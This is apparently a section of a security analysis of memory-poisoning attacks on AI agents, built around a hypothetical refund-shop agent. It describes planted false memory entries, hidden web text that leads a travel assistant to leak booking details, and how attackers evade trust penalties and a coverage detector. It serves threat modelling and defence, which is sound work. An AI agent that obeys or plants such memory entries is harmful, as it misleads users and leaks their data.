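Unfamiliar vocabulary makes an attack harder, and the shop has other good reasons to keep its inbox private. But it can't know how much of the vocabulary an attacker has already worked out, so it shouldn't count this difficulty as a defense. A credential that a program needs in order to write to the store is closer to Kerckhoffs's key, because the shop can generate it at random and change it at any time.

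### Plain false statements

The attack in *Utility Under Attack*, an August 2026 paper by Arulnidhi Karunanidhi, involves no tuning. The experiment uses LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each question in about 50 chat sessions. For each question, the memory held roughly 250 exchanges and returned 15, and a language model had to answer from those 15 alone.

For each of 120 questions, another model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer as if in ordinary conversation. It wrote them in one pass, without seeing what the retriever returned. These 360 entries made up about 1.2% of the store, and they cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. A planted entry ranked first for every question. Planted entries made up 20% of the retrieved entries, or three in 15, so the retriever returned practically all of them.

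The threat model mentions only likely questions, but the model that wrote the false entries had each exact question and its true answer, and it reused the question's key words. The attacker therefore had the best possible knowledge of the queries, though it made no effort to optimize the text. Karunanidhi calls the result a lower bound because a more determined attacker would do better. That is true of an attacker who also has the exact questions, but one who knows only the subject could do worse. The experiment gives strong evidence of how false statements affect the agent once they match the question, but only weak evidence of how often an outsider could write statements that match.

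Before storing an entry, the memory system ran it through a series of checks, including an optional language-model classifier. The checks rejected none of the 360 false entries. In a separate test, the same checks caught 83.2% of injected instructions hidden in tool outputs. The abstract pairs that figure with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless text containing suspicious words, but the detailed results give 3.5% for the version that caught 83.2%. The 1.5% rate is for a version without the classifier, which caught 62% of the injected instructions.

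Karunanidhi argues that no filter that looks only at the text could have done much better, because the entries were false but contained no instructions. This seems right. A filter that also checked the memory store could have detected a contradiction, since the true answers were already there. But people's circumstances change, and such a filter would also hold back honest updates. If a supplier really did start asking for broken glass back, the new rule would contradict the refund agent's old one.

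### A penalty for untrusted sources

The memory system, Aegis, also tries to limit the damage when it ranks entries. It labels each entry by where it came from, and gives less credit to tool outputs and web pages than to the user's own conversations. The score is a weighted sum:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + other terms

Trust is 0 for an untrusted source and 0.7 for the user's conversations. Suppose the other terms are equal. A planted entry p from an untrusted source then outranks a genuine entry g when

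wₛ × sim(p) > wₛ × sim(g) + 0.7 × wₜ

or, after rearranging,

sim(p) − sim(g) > 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

With Aegis's shipped weights (wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15), the right-hand side is 0.175. The planted entries copied the wording of the questions, so their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence, more than enough to overcome the penalty. Accuracy was 0.317 with the penalty and 0.300 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

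Raising wₜ to 0.35 and lowering wₛ to 0.45 increases the margin to 0.544. An untrusted entry with a similarity of 0.9 now ranks below any trusted entry with a similarity above about 0.36, and a store of 250 exchanges is likely to contain many of those. To look for drawbacks of this change, *Utility Under Attack* tested two further stores. One added honest entries from untrusted sources, all unrelated to the answers. The other contained no planted entries, but the evidence needed to answer each question came from an untrusted source.

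| Store | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, shipped weights | Accuracy, heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted entries are the only untrusted ones | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| Planted entries and irrelevant honest ones are untrusted | 0.317 | Not tested | 0.700 |
| Nothing planted, but the evidence is untrusted | 0.858 | Not tested | 0.042 |

The 0.700 is inflated because the penalty also removed irrelevant entries that could have distracted the model. In the last store, the penalty kept the necessary evidence out of the results for all 120 questions. The model mostly replied that it couldn't answer, which is safer than a false answer but leaves the memory useless. Karunanidhi estimates that if a tenth of the necessary evidence came from untrusted sources, the system would fail on about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer.

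The heavier penalty also affected honest entries more than planted ones. It removed every honest untrusted entry from the results in the second and third stores, but planted entries still held 8.8% of the places in the first store's results. An untrusted entry is most likely to survive a penalty if it copies the question. In the refund shop, the genuine rule about broken glass came partly from a supplier's portal, so a heavy penalty could remove that rule and still let through a planted one written for the exact complaint.

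Aegis is the author's own product, which makes the failure of its default setting more believable, since a developer has little reason to invent one. The evidence comes from a single memory system, with one embedding model and one answering model. The arithmetic applies to any ranking that adds a trust bonus to similarity, but the size of the similarity gain will differ between systems.

### What real attackers appeared to know

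Nearly all the attacks discussed so far took place in laboratories. The best evidence from outside them comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to make an assistant remember a company favorably. The companies had placed the links behind buttons for summarizing a page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, so the assistant received it as the user's own request.

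The prompts required very little knowledge. Their writers knew which assistants accept prompts through a link, and that these assistants have a memory and may obey a request to remember something. Some prompts named the subject on which the company wanted to be recommended, such as event planning or cryptocurrency, and others only asked the assistant to treat the company as a good source in future. None of the published examples depends on knowing a user's past conversations, the retriever or the model's weights. The companies hardly needed to understand the method, because free tools generate the buttons.

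These companies resemble the domain-aware attacker in one respect: they know their own market. They didn't have to research the user's questions because they had already chosen the questions they cared about.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported. It does not say how many users were affected or identify any confirmed harm. All the senders were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminals.

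The count could understate subtler attacks. Microsoft advises customers to look for links whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". If its own researchers searched in a similar way, they would have missed attackers who avoided those words or hid text in documents. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent attackers who knew little and made no effort to hide.

The 31 companies in Microsoft's report sent the prompts, and the report doesn't mention any victims retraining a model. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), who study poisoned policy documents, misread the figure as 31 organizations caught in a cycle of retraining their models while the poisoned memory stays in place.

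*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a demonstration, though it is sometimes cited as a real attack. The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running AI agents, and gave each user a separate memory. In the scenario, an outside attacker persuades a user to have the assistant read a web page. Hidden text on the page gets into the summary that the assistant saves when the session ends. The service loads this summary into later sessions, and when the user books a trip some days later, the assistant sends the booking details to the attacker.

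The imagined attacker has no access to the assistant but knows how it writes to memory. The researchers used Amazon's default summarization prompt, which the article reproduces, and fitted the hidden text to it. They didn't need to predict the later request, because the service loads the memory every time. They left Amazon's optional protection against prompt attacks off, and Amazon told them that turning it on would deal with the problem effectively. The article gives no success rate with or without the protection.

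Other security researchers have demonstrated attacks on the memories of ChatGPT and Gemini. Public evidence of criminals using memory poisoning to cause measurable losses is much harder to find. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may seldom trace a bad action back to an entry stored weeks earlier. The limited evidence is a reason to be cautious when estimating how likely an attack is, but it doesn't justify assuming an ignorant attacker, because even the promotional prompts show basic knowledge of how assistants store memories.

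### The refund agent's threat model

The shop can describe its attackers at three levels. The table uses the six kinds of knowledge described earlier and combines the retriever, storage rules and model in one row.

| | Outsider | Customer | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Runs a supplier's website | Has an ordinary account | Works in customer support |
| Way into the store | A page or document that the agent reads | Messages, attachments and feedback | Staff tools, and perhaps the database |
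| Future queries | Common subjects, and questions they made up | The same, plus the exact text of their own later messages | Thousands of real messages |
| Retriever, storage rules and model | Public documentation | The same, plus what replies reveal | The actual settings |
| Existing entries | A guess at which subjects are crowded | Entries from their own cases, if the agent reveals them | Some or all entries |
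| Task and tools | The published refund policy | The steps they see in their own case | Staff procedures, tools and payment checks |

The outsider's most promising target is a subject that the agent looks up on the supplier's site. A false statement there about which goods the supplier wants back would fit the task without containing any instruction. The outsider can probably plant only one or two entries this way and won't see whether the agent stored them. Yang and colleagues assume a similar attacker.

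A customer who attacks the shop can plant an entry in one session and write the query that retrieves it in the next, so they know the query's exact wording. The general description "ordinary user" omits this advantage. For example, the customer could plant a false record that the shop had promised them refunds without photos, and then report another broken vase. To harm other customers, they would need a memory shared between customers and would have to guess what those customers write, as the outsider does.

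The insider knows how customers word their complaints and which steps the agent normally follows. They can use this to write an entry that changes only one step. But an employee who can already issue refunds may have easier ways to steal, so the shop should ask what they would gain by poisoning the memory. One advantage is that a planted entry keeps working after the employee has left.

An attacker's knowledge may not match their access, so the shop should also test realistic combinations of the levels, such as a former support worker who has only the outsider's access. At every level, the threat model must state how many entries the attacker can plant, since extra entries can partly make up for poor knowledge of the queries.

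The outsider with domain knowledge is a reasonable minimum attacker for routine tests of any agent that reads outside content. If the agent has user accounts, the tests should also include the customer. Tests with an attacker who knows the exact wording of other people's queries are best treated as stress tests, and the shop should report their results separately.

### What each defense takes away

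When each customer has a separate memory, an attacker with an account gains much less from knowing other customers' questions, because the planted entry stays in the attacker's own store. Separate memories don't stop a customer who wants to cheat the shop, or keep out a web page that the victim asks the agent to read. Unit 42 gave every user a separate memory, which limited the attack to one victim but didn't prevent it.

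Source labels make knowing the query's wording less useful to an attacker only if the system uses the labels to restrict an entry. Ahad and colleagues label uploaded documents as external and remove certain instructions from them before an agent reads them, so knowing how to phrase a convincing policy helps an attacker less. In one set of 55 tests, the labels always survived, but the defense stopped only 38 attacks. It worked in all 24 finance tests but in only 14 of 31 tests on health records, where two of the models kept including patient identifiers even after the instructions were removed. In a separate comparison, the defense blocked 107 of 110 attacks.

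Labels also have to be kept when the agent rewrites information. When the refund agent reads a supplier's page and summarizes the case, the new entry may look like the agent's own experience. An attacker who knows the storage rules can exploit this, and Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this gap. A safer rule would give each summary the label of its least trusted source, but much of the agent's memory would then count as untrusted because many of its cases involve a supplier's page.

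Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the top-k places untrusted entries can take, but hasn't built or tested this. A low enough limit would stop an attacker from filling the results, however well they know the question. In the main experiment, planted entries took three of 15 places, so a limit of three would have changed nothing. With a limit of one, the model would still receive one false statement, along with more of the genuine evidence. Untrusted entries would also compete for that one place, and an entry that copies the question would usually rank above the supplier's honest information. Knowing the question's exact wording would therefore still help an attacker, though less than it does without a limit.

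Knowing the agent's task and tools helps an attacker less when consequential actions require confirmation. If the payment system sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, a planted instruction to send them to another account has no effect, even if the attacker predicts the complaint perfectly and the agent follows the instruction. The check must not rely on the agent's memory. A person who approves hundreds of refunds a day may stop reading them, so a fixed, automatic check against the order record is better where possible. Confirmation does little against false advice or biased recommendations, because they involve no action that anyone would think to confirm.

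### Wide retrieval and detection

An entry that the retriever returns for many different requests can do more damage but may also be easier to notice. Ahad and colleagues claim that attackers can't avoid this trade-off. They planted fake company policies in a store shared by three agents, each of which sent its own kind of query. The policies were meant to make the agents include customer or patient identifiers in reports. The attacker knew the domain and its regulations but not the agents' exact queries, although the researchers worded some policies to suit all three kinds of query.

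Their detector measures how different the queries are that return the same document. For n queries, the score is

coverage = the sum of (1 − qᵢ · qⱼ) over all ordered pairs of different queries that both return the document, divided by n(n − 1)

All query vectors have length 1. The 18 planted documents that were scored had a coverage between about 1.48 and 1.54, and the eight harmless ones all had a coverage of 0. Five planted documents were then each changed in five ways to make retrieval narrower. In 11 of the 25 versions, coverage fell below the detector's threshold and the attack stopped working. No version fell below the threshold while staying as effective as before.

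The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only eight harmless documents. A general rule, such as one telling agents to protect personal data, could reasonably match all three kinds of query. One reported coverage score, 1.54, is also impossible under the published formula. If every query returns the document, coverage equals 1 − r, where r is the average similarity between different queries. For three vectors of length 1, r can't be lower than −0.5, so coverage can't exceed 1.5. Counting each pair twice could produce 1.54, but the paper doesn't explain the score.

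The paper states the trade-off as a theorem but supports it mainly with the 25 variants and an informal argument. The trade-off also depends on the paper's definition of the success rate as the share of the three queries whose output contains the forbidden identifier. If that definition applies here too, a document that reaches only one agent can succeed on only about a third of the queries, so narrower retrieval lowers the score almost automatically.

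An attacker who targets one kind of request gains nothing from wide coverage. We assumed earlier that complaints about double billing have an average similarity of 0.64, so an entry that the retriever returns for all of them has a coverage of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, far below the threshold of about 1.48. Messages to the shop as a whole have an average similarity of 0.09, so even an entry returned for every message would have a coverage of only 0.91. The shop could lower the threshold to 0.3, but then a genuine rule about double billing would also trigger the alarm.

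Ahad and colleagues also concede that an attacker can plant several narrow entries, one for each agent. This requires more writes and probably more knowledge of how the agents divide their work, but each entry stays below the threshold. The trade-off therefore mostly constrains an attacker who wants one entry to affect unrelated requests. It does much less to stop an attacker who knows the domain and targets a single task, and most threat models should include that attacker.

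### A test that varies only knowledge

Comparing attackers who have the shop's website with attackers who have its staff manual, as suggested earlier, needs a more detailed design. The shop could run the comparison on a copy of its agent that can't make real payments.

The test needs four groups of writers drawn from the same pool, who could be people or fresh runs of the same language model. They all receive the public website and the same harmful aim. One group gets nothing else, one also gets 200 past customer messages, one also gets the staff manual, and one gets both. Writers learn mainly vocabulary from the messages and mainly the task from the manual, so comparing the groups can separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge. A fifth group could receive the exact test messages, which would show how much any attacker could gain from knowing the queries better.

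Everything else has to stay fixed:

- The store, which the tester restores from the same copy after every trial.
- The retriever, the storage rules, k and the language model.
- The route into the store, the number of planted entries and their maximum length.
- The later customer messages, none of which appear in the writers' sample.

The tester then reports the storage, retrieval and use rates, along with their product. If one group gets only its plainest entries stored, those entries may also be the easiest to retrieve, which would make the comparison unfair. The tester can avoid this by repeating the retrieval test with every entry placed directly in the store, and the use test with every entry placed directly in the model's context. A run with no planted entry shows how often the agent takes the harmful action anyway.

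It would also help to measure how well the agent handles ordinary refunds during the attack. As *Utility Under Attack* points out, an attack can fail to produce the attacker's answer and still make the memory useless.

The test should have many writers as well as many customer messages, because fifty results from one planted entry mostly reflect that entry. Each group needs about 97 independent results, or roughly 100 separately written entries, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between retrieval rates of 40% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

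If the customer messages raise retrieval sharply, a leaked inbox would make the shop's memory easier to attack. If they make little difference, the website already gives attackers most of the vocabulary they need. If the manual raises the use rate but not retrieval, the shop should spend more effort on checking the agent's actions than on hiding how its customers write.
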